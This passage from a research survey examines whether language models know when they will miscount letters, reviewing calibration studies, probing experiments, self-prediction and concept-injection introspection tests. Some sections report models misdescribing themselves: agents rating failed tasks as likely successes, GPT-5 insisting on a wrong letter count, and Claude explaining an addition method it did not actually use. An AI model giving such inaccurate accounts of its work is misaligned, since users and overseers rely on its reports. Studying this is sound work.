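| 33% for every word | 33% | 0 points | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 67% for half the words, 0% for the rest | 33% | 0 points | 0.11 | 0.88 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not calibration.

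### What is known about letters

No published study seems to have measured models' stated confidence when they spell words or count letters, or whether they assign lower probabilities to wrong counts. Most conclusions about letters below are therefore inferences from other tasks.

The direct evidence is anecdotal. In August 2025, users of the newly released GPT-5 shared conversations in which it insisted that "blueberry" has three b's, even after they repeatedly objected. A model can also doubt a correct answer. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) prints the reasoning of a model that correctly found the r's in "strawberry" at positions 3, 8 and 9 and then wrote "I always thought strawberry has two Rs". That remembered wrong answer led the model to count again and question the spelling.

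*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that models made most of their errors on letters that occur more than once in a word, a pattern that a model could use to predict its mistakes. But the model would first have to determine whether the letter repeats, which is a large part of the original problem. For example, a model that always answers "1" is right exactly when the letter occurs once. To predict its errors reliably, it would need information that would also have let it avoid many of them. It could still make a rough guess about whether it will be wrong from the length of the word.

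### Confidence on other tasks

On other tasks, models are usually too confident, and more so when the task is hard. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% across 11 models. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from law school admission tests but mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

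These question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built one in which they could vary difficulty alone. They told the models a person's sex and an age the person had reached, then asked them to guess the age of death and estimate the probability that the guess would be within a certain number of years. Official life tables gave the true probability. The models' confidence rose with the margin, but less than the true probability did. With a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The correlation between stated and true probabilities was 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the six others.

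If letter questions follow this pattern, small models that answer immediately should be badly overconfident, because the task is hard for them. The leading models, which make very few errors on simple symbolic tasks when they reason first, could even be slightly underconfident. Good calibration would also be easy for them and tell us little, because a model that is right 98% of the time is calibrated if it always reports 98% confidence.

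Researchers have also asked models to predict their success before they start a task. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, did this with 100 tasks that an AI agent has to complete by typing commands into a computer:

| Model | Average prediction | Actual success | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | about 86% | 73% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | about 77% | 55% | 22 points |
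| Qwen3.5-9B | about 80% | 42% | 38 points |

The models' predictions differ much less than their success rates, so most of the difference in overconfidence comes from how well they do the tasks. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B was more realistic on another task, where it predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts.

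Even a very capable model can overestimate what it can solve. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports on a model that tried to resolve 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The probabilities it gave implied that it would resolve about 54 of them, but it resolved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better), whereas predicting a 10% chance of success every time would have scored about 0.09. The model often mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a full proof.

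Its confidence was still useful for ranking the problems. It resolved three of the eight conjectures it gave an 80% to 89% chance, but only two of the 42 it gave a 50% to 59% chance. The AUROC was 0.714, which is rather uncertain with only nine successes, but other research found a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models from three families predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models improved.

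*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) found that models generally did poorly at predicting features of their own responses, including whether they would find a question difficult. Larger or more capable models did not consistently do better here either.

The way researchers ask also matters. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) cites a finding that more than 78% of confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers, which leaves little room to distinguish one word from another. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a model's estimate of how much effort a task will take predicts success better than its stated confidence does. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that when coding agents reviewed tasks that had in fact failed, they gave a success probability of at least 70% in 72% of cases, compared with 45% when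 their instructions were adversarial. So a model's first answer about its confidence doesn't always use all the information it has.

### A general rule or a signal about the word

A model could get a good estimate of its chance of error in two ways. It could have learned a general rule, such as "models like me are bad at counting letters", from the many web pages that make fun of the strawberry mistake. Or it could have a signal about the particular word, for instance because it retrieves some tokens' letters more strongly than others'. Such a signal would be especially useful for under-trained tokens, whose letters the model has had little chance to learn.

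The general rule is enough for calibration, and would lead the guessing model to say 33% every time. To do better, the model has to distinguish between words, but even this doesn't require access to its own state, since an outside observer can also predict that long words with repeated letters will cause more trouble.

Researchers can test whether a model's confidence reflects something specific to that model by comparing it with another model's results. If Claude's confidence predicts Gemini's results as well as Claude's own, it is probably an estimate of how hard the question is for models in general.

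Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, made this comparison for 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six sets of questions about facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Each model had to predict, with a yes or no, whether it could answer each question. Moran and Whiting then compared pairs of models on the questions where one predicted yes and the other no. If both models can predict their own abilities, the one that predicted yes should do better on those questions.

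They found hardly any such relationship, and the small effect that remained disappeared once they accounted for some models being better overall. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Moran and Whiting read the models' reasoning on mathematics, which had looked like an exception, and found that the reasoning models were solving the problems before saying whether they could.

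However, a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how confident a model is. A model that is 60% sure of one answer and 95% sure of another says yes to both. On three of the six question sets, a standard statistical model given simple features of the text in which the language models reasoned about their confidence predicted success better than the typical language model's own verdict did. The language models could therefore have had more information about their chances than they reported.

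### *Masked by Consensus*

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for this information in the models' hidden states rather than in their output. They gave the same questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B and recorded whether each model's answer was right. Three sets of questions tested factual knowledge and two tested mathematics.

They then trained probes to predict whether a model, such as Llama, would answer correctly. One probe used Llama's hidden state at the end of the question, before Llama had answered. Other probes predicted Llama's correctness from Qwen's or Gemma's hidden states for the same question. If Llama's states contain private information about whether it will answer correctly, the probe that uses them should be more accurate.

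Over all the questions, probes on another model's states generally predicted a model's success about as well as probes on its own states. The exception was Gemma, whose own states had a small advantage on factual questions. But Gemma's states were also the best for predicting the other models' success, so this advantage may only mean that Gemma represents questions in more useful detail.

But the comparison was flawed because the models tended to get the same questions right and wrong. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe on Qwen's states can predict Llama's success fairly well just by predicting Qwen's. If Qwen's states contain private information about its own chances, that information also helps predict Llama's success, which hides any advantage Llama's states have.

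Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could then have learned to reverse its prediction about the other model. The probe on the model's own states now did better than the competing probes on every factual question set for all three models. It closed about 5% of the gap between the best competing probe and a perfect score. It had no advantage in mathematics.

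A follow-up added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B. These are the differences in AUROC between a model's own probe and the best probe on another model's states, averaged over layers:

| Model | Mintaka (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
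| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

The advantage on factual questions is consistent but very small, though in the best single layer it was larger, up to 0.08. Judging from the published figures, even a model's own probe had an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.57 on these questions, where guessing gives 0.5. The result is good evidence that private information exists, but this information would hardly help anyone decide which answers to trust.

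Part of the gap may also arise because Qwen's states contain information about Qwen's own success, which would mislead the competing probe on questions where Llama has the opposite result. This would still mean that models have private information, but the gap would overstate how much a model knows about itself that others can't work out.

The advantage was absent in the early layers and appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues think the advantage reflects whether the model retrieves a fact from memory. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself, which every model can read.

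In letter counting, retrieving a token's letters resembles recalling a fact, and adding them up resembles arithmetic. If the result carries over to this task, a model might have a weak private signal about whether it can spell a word, but not about whether it will count the letters correctly. Researchers could check this by running the same experiment on words that one model miscounts and another counts correctly.

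### When a wrong answer feels like a right one

Even a signal about retrieval is seriously limited, because a model can retrieve the wrong thing as easily as the right one. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and only indirectly whether its answer is right.

Cheang and colleagues had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 factual statements and divided its errors into two groups. Some errors had little to do with the subject. For example, a model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may name Portland as her birthplace. Other errors came from a strong association. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names so often occur together. To separate the groups, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's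 prediction changed.

They then tested how well various methods could distinguish each group from correct answers:

| Method | Errors without an association (AUROC) | Errors from an association (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on internal states | 0.91–0.93 | 0.58–0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Training the model to decline questions it would get wrong had a similar result. After training on questions of the Brenda Johnston kind, it declined 82% of new ones, but after training on the Obama kind instead, it declined only 33% of new ones.

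The contrast results partly from how the categories were defined. Cheang and colleagues counted an error as associated only if it depended on the subject more strongly than correct answers do on average, so these errors were bound to resemble correct answers in at least that respect. Only 1,406 of the 8,787 errors were associated, but the share was higher for well-known subjects, which people presumably ask about more often.

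Familiar words could cause the same problem with letters. A model that has read many times that "strawberry" has two r's may recall this error as readily as a fact. It should be more likely to notice that it can't spell an obscure fragment.

Special training improves a model's predictions, but it may not remove this weakness. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with their accuracy at only 0.04. Afterwards, a probe trained together with each model reached 0.73 on topics absent from the training data.

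Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with the models' *output consistency*, which measures how strongly a model favours one answer, right or wrong. With M options of probabilities p₁, …, p_M, it is

C = 1 − H / log M, where H = − Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

C is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

For Qwen3.5-9B, predictions on new medical topics correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions were more like the training questions, they correlated at 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The models seem to have learned to predict their accuracy on familiar kinds of questions and to rely on consistency elsewhere. As a result, their confidence was far too high on medical questions where they kept choosing the same wrong answer.

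Consistency would be a particularly poor guide to whether a model has counted letters correctly. Suppose a model always gives "1" a probability of 98%, and "2" and "3" 1% each. Its consistency is 0.90 for every word, but if the three counts are equally common, the model is right only a third of the time. Training on letter questions might solve this problem for similar questions, but Yax and colleagues' results give little reason to expect the improvement to spread to other tasks.

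### If the right count is inside the model

Probes can sometimes read the correct count from a model's hidden states even when its answer is wrong. In such cases the model is sometimes less confident in its answer. *Tokenization counts* (2024) examined 53 arithmetic errors in which a model was off by one. The correct token was the second most probable every time, so the model's probabilities gave some indication of both the error and the right answer.

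The warning can be weak, though. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven models how many items were in a list of 3 to 15. When the correct count was odd, Qwen 2.5-32B often gave a neighboring even number. For a list of 11 items, after writing the first "1", it assigned a probability of 88.5% to "2" and 11.1% to the correct digit, "1". Anyone who took these probabilities as the model's confidence would trust the wrong answer, "12".

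When the seven models answered wrongly, probes in the last layer still recovered the correct count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with 11% to 26% for always guessing the most common count. The probes may have relied partly on the prompt's length in tokens, which rises with the number of items, as it did in Venkatesh's lists of apples. But if the last layer does contain the count, the model has the information it needs to detect its mistake, because that count differs from the number it is about to write.

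Whether the model uses this information when asked how sure it is depends on where its stated confidence comes from. If the confidence reflects the final probabilities, it will be high for "12". If it comes from a general rule about lists, it will be the same for 10 items as for 11, although in one comparison Qwen was right every time with 10 and only 5% of the time with 11. Its confidence will fall on the lists it gets wrong only if it compares the internal count with its answer. Researchers could test this by asking for confidence on lists where the probe's count differs from the model's answer. For letters, there is weaker evidence that a correct count exists inside the model, and if the model never counted, it has no internal count to compare with its answer.

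### Spelling out the word or running code

In practice, the most important thing is that a model takes more care when it needs to. It can write out the letters before counting, or run a line of code if it has a programming tool. Either takes little effort, but an overconfident model may answer without doing them.

Let p be the model's estimate that it will be right if it answers at once, q the estimate if it spells the word out first, and c the cost of doing so, as a fraction of the value of a right answer. Spelling out is worthwhile if

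q − p > c.

Suppose q is 0.99 and c is 0.05. A model that is guessing among three counts has p = 0.33, and if it estimates p accurately, it should spell out the word. If the same model estimates p at 0.95, the estimated gain from spelling is only 0.04, which is less than c, so it answers at once and is usually wrong.

Barkan and colleagues found this pattern with programming tasks. They offered models a series of nine contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, and chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Each model could see the results of its earlier attempts, but GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to be more cautious in general. By the fifth contract it was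 accepting only about half and making more money, although it had not become any better at telling which tasks it could solve.

Low confidence doesn't reliably lead to more effort. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) measured nine models' confidence before and after reasoning, and compared it with their accuracy and the length of their reasoning. Accuracy mostly rose with confidence. Anthropic's models often reasoned less when they were confident, but several open models reasoned more.

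How often a model uses a tool is weak evidence of whether it knows when it needs one. *From Proof to Program* (2025) gave models math problems chosen to encourage the use of code. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of them and GPT-5 on 73.7%. A model that runs code on nearly every problem can't be deciding based on its chances of solving each one. Models can also use tools unnecessarily, and *SMART* (2025) reports that training a model to choose between a tool and its own reasoning cut such calls by up to half.

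A model may only need to spell out every word by habit to handle letter questions, without knowing which words are difficult. Spelling out "strawberry" takes about ten short steps, so the habit rarely wastes much computation. Users can get the same effect by turning on reasoning for every question. A correct answer after careful spelling is therefore no evidence that the model expected to fail without it.

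Nobody seems to have published a test of how well models decide when to spell out a word or run code before answering a letter question. One could first make a model answer a large set of questions immediately, several times each, to find out which words it miscounts. The model would then get the same questions with the option of taking one of those extra steps for a small penalty. If it has some information about which words it will miscount, it should take the extra step more often for those words than for others of the same length and with the same number of repeated letters.

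## When a model describes its own limits, what is the description based on?

When people ask a chatbot to count letters, it may add a warning such as "I see tokens, not letters, so I may miscount." The warning describes the model's input and presents it as the cause of a possible error.

The description of the input is true of most models. Whether the prediction is true depends on the model and on whether it reasons before answering. The explanation is only partly right, because Qwen3.8-27B was also very bad at counting Chinese characters, many of which are single tokens, and small models miscounted lists in which every item was a visible token.

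A model could write a warning about its own limits without any access to its own workings, because people have published many similar warnings. How informative the warning is to a user therefore depends on where it came from.

### Five possible sources

| Source | How it could lead to the warning |
|---|---|
| Human writing | Web pages explain that chatbots read tokens and miscount the r's in "strawberry" |
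| Training by the developer | The company rewards answers that admit this weakness |
| Instructions supplied at run time | The company puts a note about counting in front of every conversation |
| Earlier output | The conversation already contains a miscount or a user's complaint about one |
| Internal state | The model has trouble retrieving this word's letters, and the warning depends on that |

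Only the last source could give the model information that a user lacks about this word. The sources can also combine, for instance if training teaches a model to repeat what it has read about tokenizers.

Human writing describes older models, so a new model that no longer miscounts may still warn that it does. A model can also fail to apply a correct general description to itself. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The model usually answered that it had no such setting, and in one case added that "traditional language models" do.

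Earlier output is evidence that the user can also see, and it may come from a different model. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells the model that users can switch models mid-conversation. If one model miscounts and the user then switches to another, the second may apologise for a weakness it doesn't have.

### Anthropic's instructions on counting letters

A *system prompt* is text that a developer places before a conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Anthropic publishes the ones for Claude's website and apps, and Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) includes two sets of instructions about counting letters:

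| Date | Model | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| October and November 2024 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude can count accurately only if it writes a number after each item. For a long text, it should tell the user that it can only approximate unless it copies out every item. |
| February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude should think step by step, give each item a number, and answer only after counting. |

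The 2024 version gives a procedure and also describes the model's limits. If Claude Sonnet 3.5 warned a user in the app that its count of a long text was approximate, it may have been following this instruction. In that case, the warning would still be useful, but it would be based on what Anthropic's staff knew, presumably from watching the model miscount.

The 2025 version kept only the procedure. According to *comparing system prompts across claude versions* (2025), Claude 4 no longer needed such an instruction, "almost certainly" because Anthropic had trained the model to count step by step. This is an outsider's plausible inference. It would mean the behaviour moved from an instruction anyone can read into the model's weights, where it is much harder to trace.

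Researchers can partly separate these two sources because the published prompts don't apply to developers who use Claude through its API. If the same model warned about miscounting in the app but not through the API, the prompt would be the likely reason. If it warned in both, researchers would still have to work out whether the warning came from developer training or from something else the model had read. That reading could include Anthropic's prompts, which are on the web, so a later model could learn from them what an earlier Claude could not do.

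Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 3.7 that its knowledge of itself was limited to the prompt and to public information. Repeating this to users is cautious, but it isn't evidence about what the model can detect internally. Even a model with some introspective ability would presumably deny having it after reading that instruction.

A model can check some of its limits, which gives it a better basis for describing them than memory or introspection. For example, the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 requires it to search for a suitable tool before it says that it has no access to something, such as the user's calendar. If the model then says "I don't have access to your calendar", it is reporting the result of that search.

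### What counts as introspection?

Researchers disagree about how closely a self-description must depend on the model's internal state to count as introspection. The warning about tokens counts under some of their definitions but not others.

*Looking Inward*, by Binder and colleagues, says that a model M1 knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given all of M1's training data and the same question, does not. "I see tokens, not letters" fails this test, because M2 could learn it from web pages in M1's training data. "I may miscount" is less clear. One of the paper's examples is the statement "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". M2 could draw the same conclusion if M1's training included many corrections of its multiplication. Otherwise, the statement could be introspective.

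Under Comșa and Shanahan's less demanding definition, a self-report is introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. They don't consider Gemini's account of writing a short poem about elephants introspective. The account included a claim that it had read the poem aloud several times, and they think the model was imitating the way people describe writing. By the same reasoning, a warning that merely repeats what people write about tokenizers would not be introspective, even though it is true.

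They do accept some reports about temperature as introspection. A model divides each token's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. In the seahorse example, the fish emoji had a probability of 64% at a temperature of 1. It would have 86% at 0.5 and 46% at 2, so a higher temperature produces more surprising text. When Gemini wrote something, read it, and correctly judged that its temperature was low, the temperature had influenced the judgment through the text. By this definition, a model that miscounts "strawberry", notices the mistake and then says it is bad at counting could also be introspecting.

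Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this counts too much as introspection. In their example, someone takes a sleeping patient's temperature. The patient wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, but nobody would call this introspection. They require a process that is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The general warning about tokens clearly fails this test, since a user can look up the same information.

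They also tested the temperature example with four GPT and Gemini models, at settings from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. In a second test, the models judged temperature no better than chance, and did no better on their own sentences than on other models' sentences.

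This shows that an accurate report can be causally linked to what it describes and still be of little use. But it is weak evidence about introspection in general, because the program that runs the model applies the temperature after the last layer. The hidden states reflect the setting only through the words already chosen, so even full access to them would not have helped.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions:

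1. The description is accurate.
2. It depends on the state it describes, so it would change if the state were different.
3. That influence is internal and doesn't pass through text the model has already written.
4. The model has an internal representation of the fact that it is in this state, and doesn't just put the state into words.

His example is a model that calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models. The statement is accurate, but it can fail the second condition because the model may only have learned to say so. "I see tokens, not letters" looks like the same sort of statement. One could test this on the original Qwen3.8-27B and the version that Zhang and colleagues converted to read bytes. If the byte version still said that it sees tokens and not letters, the statement would not depend on what the model receives.

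### Predicting its own answers

*Looking Inward* provides the best-known evidence that a model can know something about itself that another model can't learn from the same examples. Binder and colleagues asked models hypothetical questions about their own output. For instance, a model might complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers gave it the same phrase and asked what the second character of its response would be. To answer "u" correctly, the model had to predict its own word and know how it is spelled, without writing out any reasoning.

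Without training, the models did about as well as a program that always gives the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained other models on the same examples, to see whether those could predict the first model equally well:

| Model being predicted | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other |
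|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (by GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (by Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the difference can't be due to one of them being more capable. More examples would probably not have closed it, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama hardly improved after 10,000 examples. For the older GPT-3.5, however, the advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

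In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. The model evidently did not just repeat what it had learned about itself in the earlier training.

The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves, with early layers working out what the model would write and later layers extracting the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer. Llama's accuracy was 74.5%, and GPT-4o's was 76.5%.

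This kind of self-knowledge would not support the warning about miscounting. A model that always says "strawberry" has two r's could simulate itself perfectly and predict that it will answer "2". To know that it will be wrong, it would also need the right count or some sign that its own count is unreliable.

### Grammar judgments

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer another explanation for the advantage in self-prediction. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. If Llama predicts its own behavior better than GPT-4o does, the reason may be that the two models process language differently, not that Llama has special access to its own states. Testing the pair in both directions doesn't rule out this explanation, since GPT-4o also resembles itself more than it resembles Llama.

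They therefore compared models that are nearly identical, including copies of OLMo-2 that differ only in the random numbers used to start training. Their test used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in a small detail. The probabilities that a model gives to the two sentences show which one it prefers:

D = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

They also asked each model directly which sentence was better, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and calculated a similar score M from the probabilities of its possible replies. If a model can introspect, its M should follow its own D more closely than the D of a nearly identical model.

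Across 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, M agreed better with D when the two came from similar models, but coming from the same model did not increase the agreement further. A second experiment, in which models had to choose the more likely next word, had the same result. The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly, so they understood what the researchers were asking. They seem to answer such questions from general knowledge of grammar, without using the probabilities they would use when writing.

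The result is strong evidence against a large introspective advantage on this task, but weaker evidence against a small one. The correlation between M and D was never above 0.25, even within a single model, so a difference between a model and its twin would be hard to detect. Two of the four word-prediction tests used nonsense, and the models chose more or less at random on them. Song, Mahowald and Hu also acknowledge that larger closed models might do better.

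The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because Binder and colleagues' models predicted themselves poorly before special training, and the grammar study used no such training. The remaining dispute is whether the training taught the models to use private information or to exploit the fact that each model resembles itself more closely than it resembles other models. Training OLMo's near-identical copies to predict one another would help settle this.

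The grammar result applies fairly directly to the letter warning. A model asked whether it can count the letters in a word may answer from general knowledge about language models, even if its hidden states contain better information about that word.

### Injected concepts

Lindsey avoided the problem of comparing models by changing a model's internal state himself. He recorded Claude's hidden states while it read text about a concept, or text with some property such as being all in capitals, and subtracted its hidden states for neutral text. The difference is a list of numbers v that represents the concept. He then added a multiple of it to the hidden states in an unrelated conversation:

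h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The prompt explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" into the model and asked whether it noticed one.

In one example, where v represented capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought, which it related to loudness or shouting. It reported this before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and some other models succeeded less often.

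Another experiment is closer to what happens when a model makes a mistake. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's side of the conversation and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally answered that it was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the hidden states before the word appeared, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same both times, so the answer depended partly on the earlier hidden states.

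These experiments meet the conditions of internal influence better than anything based on conversation alone. But Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and says the models may invent the details they add, such as a thought feeling "overly intense". He also acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence for his fourth condition.

### Noticing a change without identifying it

Two groups repeated the injection experiment with open models in 2026. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and two very large models. These are the results, leaving out incoherent answers:

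| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injected thought (range over layers) | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Also named the right concept (range over layers) | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| Reported one when there was none | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models noticed injections much more often than they could identify the concept. They raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but with only 30 trials the true rate could still be almost 10%. Their wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete things unrelated to the injected concept.

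Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. When they name the right concept, this may be because the injection also makes them more likely to write about it. In support of this view, putting the concept's name into the conversation beforehand improved Qwen's naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection by at most 11.4.

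Injection also made Qwen more likely to say yes to some odd questions. With one setting, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. In many layers, it was about as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore base their conclusion on layers where Qwen's reports about itself were clearly more frequent than these errors. They still regard the reports in those layers as a limited kind of introspection.

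In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel are more sceptical. Lindsey's test had only normal trials and trials with an injection, so a model that merely notices something odd would pass. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its hidden states. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama did about as well as chance, and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened.

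They argue that even private information is not enough for introspection in a strong sense, because everything a model does uses its hidden states. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the hidden state is unusually large. The rule could be very accurate without representing anything about the model's thoughts. They would describe Binder and colleagues' results the same way, because a model can run through its own answer without representing that it is doing so.

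Lindsey can reply that he makes no claim about the mechanism and says it may be shallow. The critics also had to test other models, because this kind of access to Claude models isn't available outside Anthropic. Their results show that the injection test can't distinguish introspection from a general sense that something is odd, but they don't show which Claude has.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can change a state that only they have access to. Four models wrote the same fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition, the model received an unexplained score that a probe had calculated from its hidden states. Because the words stayed the same, the model could raise the score only by changing its internal state. In the middle layers, with sentences from film reviews, the probe's readings rose even when the scores were random, and across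 all the tests any effect of the real scores was small and inconsistent. This is weak evidence about self-description, because a model might be able to detect a state that it can't control.

An injected concept is also a large, artificial disturbance. Trouble with the letters of one token would be much smaller and need not be unusual. A model that always defaults to "1" is in its normal state when it miscounts, so it might miss this kind of error even if it could reliably detect when something is odd.

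### How Claude said it added two numbers

Models also describe how they arrived at an answer, and these descriptions can be wrong even when the answer is right. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and later layers combined the two into 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had done this, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens.

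Claude describes a correct method of addition that would have given the right answer, so a user can't tell from the text that Claude didn't use it. The description probably differs from what Claude did because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned separately to add by predicting the results of sums. Nothing in that training rewarded a match between the two. The same may have happened with the elephant poem.

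If the model does carry the 1 in writing before it answers, the description is much more likely to be true. But a reader can see the written steps too, so the model has no advantage in describing them. It can also reach one result in its written steps and give another as its final answer, as some of the small models that Kelly and colleagues examined did.

The same mistake seems possible with letters. A model that gave the number of r's in "strawberry" at once might claim to have gone through the word letter by letter, although its text shows no such steps. The experiments on spelling and counting in the earlier sections compared models' internal states with their answers, not with their explanations of those answers.

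In their work on line breaks, Gurnee and colleagues changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal character count. One could make that comparison by repeating the change and then asking the model how long the line is and how it knows. If the length it gave changed too, that answer would depend on the internal count. If the model still said that it had counted the characters one by one, its explanation would be as unreliable as the one about addition.

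### General truths and particular answers

When a model writes "I may miscount", the statement can be true of language models in general, true of that model in particular, or informative about the answer it comes with. Each of these needs different evidence.

Published research shows that models in general sometimes miscount letters, but finding out whether a particular model does requires testing it on many words under the conditions in which people use it. A leading model that reasons before answering may almost never miscount. Its warning that it miscounts letters would then be out of date, even if it accurately described small or older models.

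To find out whether the warning says anything about a particular answer, one has to compare right answers with wrong ones. Suppose a model miscounts 10% of the words people ask about. (These numbers are invented.)

| When the model warns | Errors among answers with a warning | Errors among answers without one |
|---|---|---|
| On every word | 10% | – |
| On a random half of the words | 10% | 10% |
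| On 60% of the words it miscounts and 10% of the others | 40% | 5% |

All three models can truthfully warn that they may miscount, but a user can tell which answers to check only from the last one's warnings. A fixed instruction in a system prompt or a habit learned from web pages can produce the warning on every word. The model needs information about the individual word to produce the pattern in the last row.

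As with stated confidence, that information could come from a simple rule about the word rather than from introspection. Only a comparison with other models' errors would show whether the warning draws on information private to the model.

Users have less reason to care whether a model's warning is based on word length or on its internal state than how often the warning is wrong. A warning based on word length is still useful if it is right often enough. The basis matters more to researchers who want to ask a model about things they can't check, because they need some reason to think its description reflects its internal state.

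### Reading the state from outside

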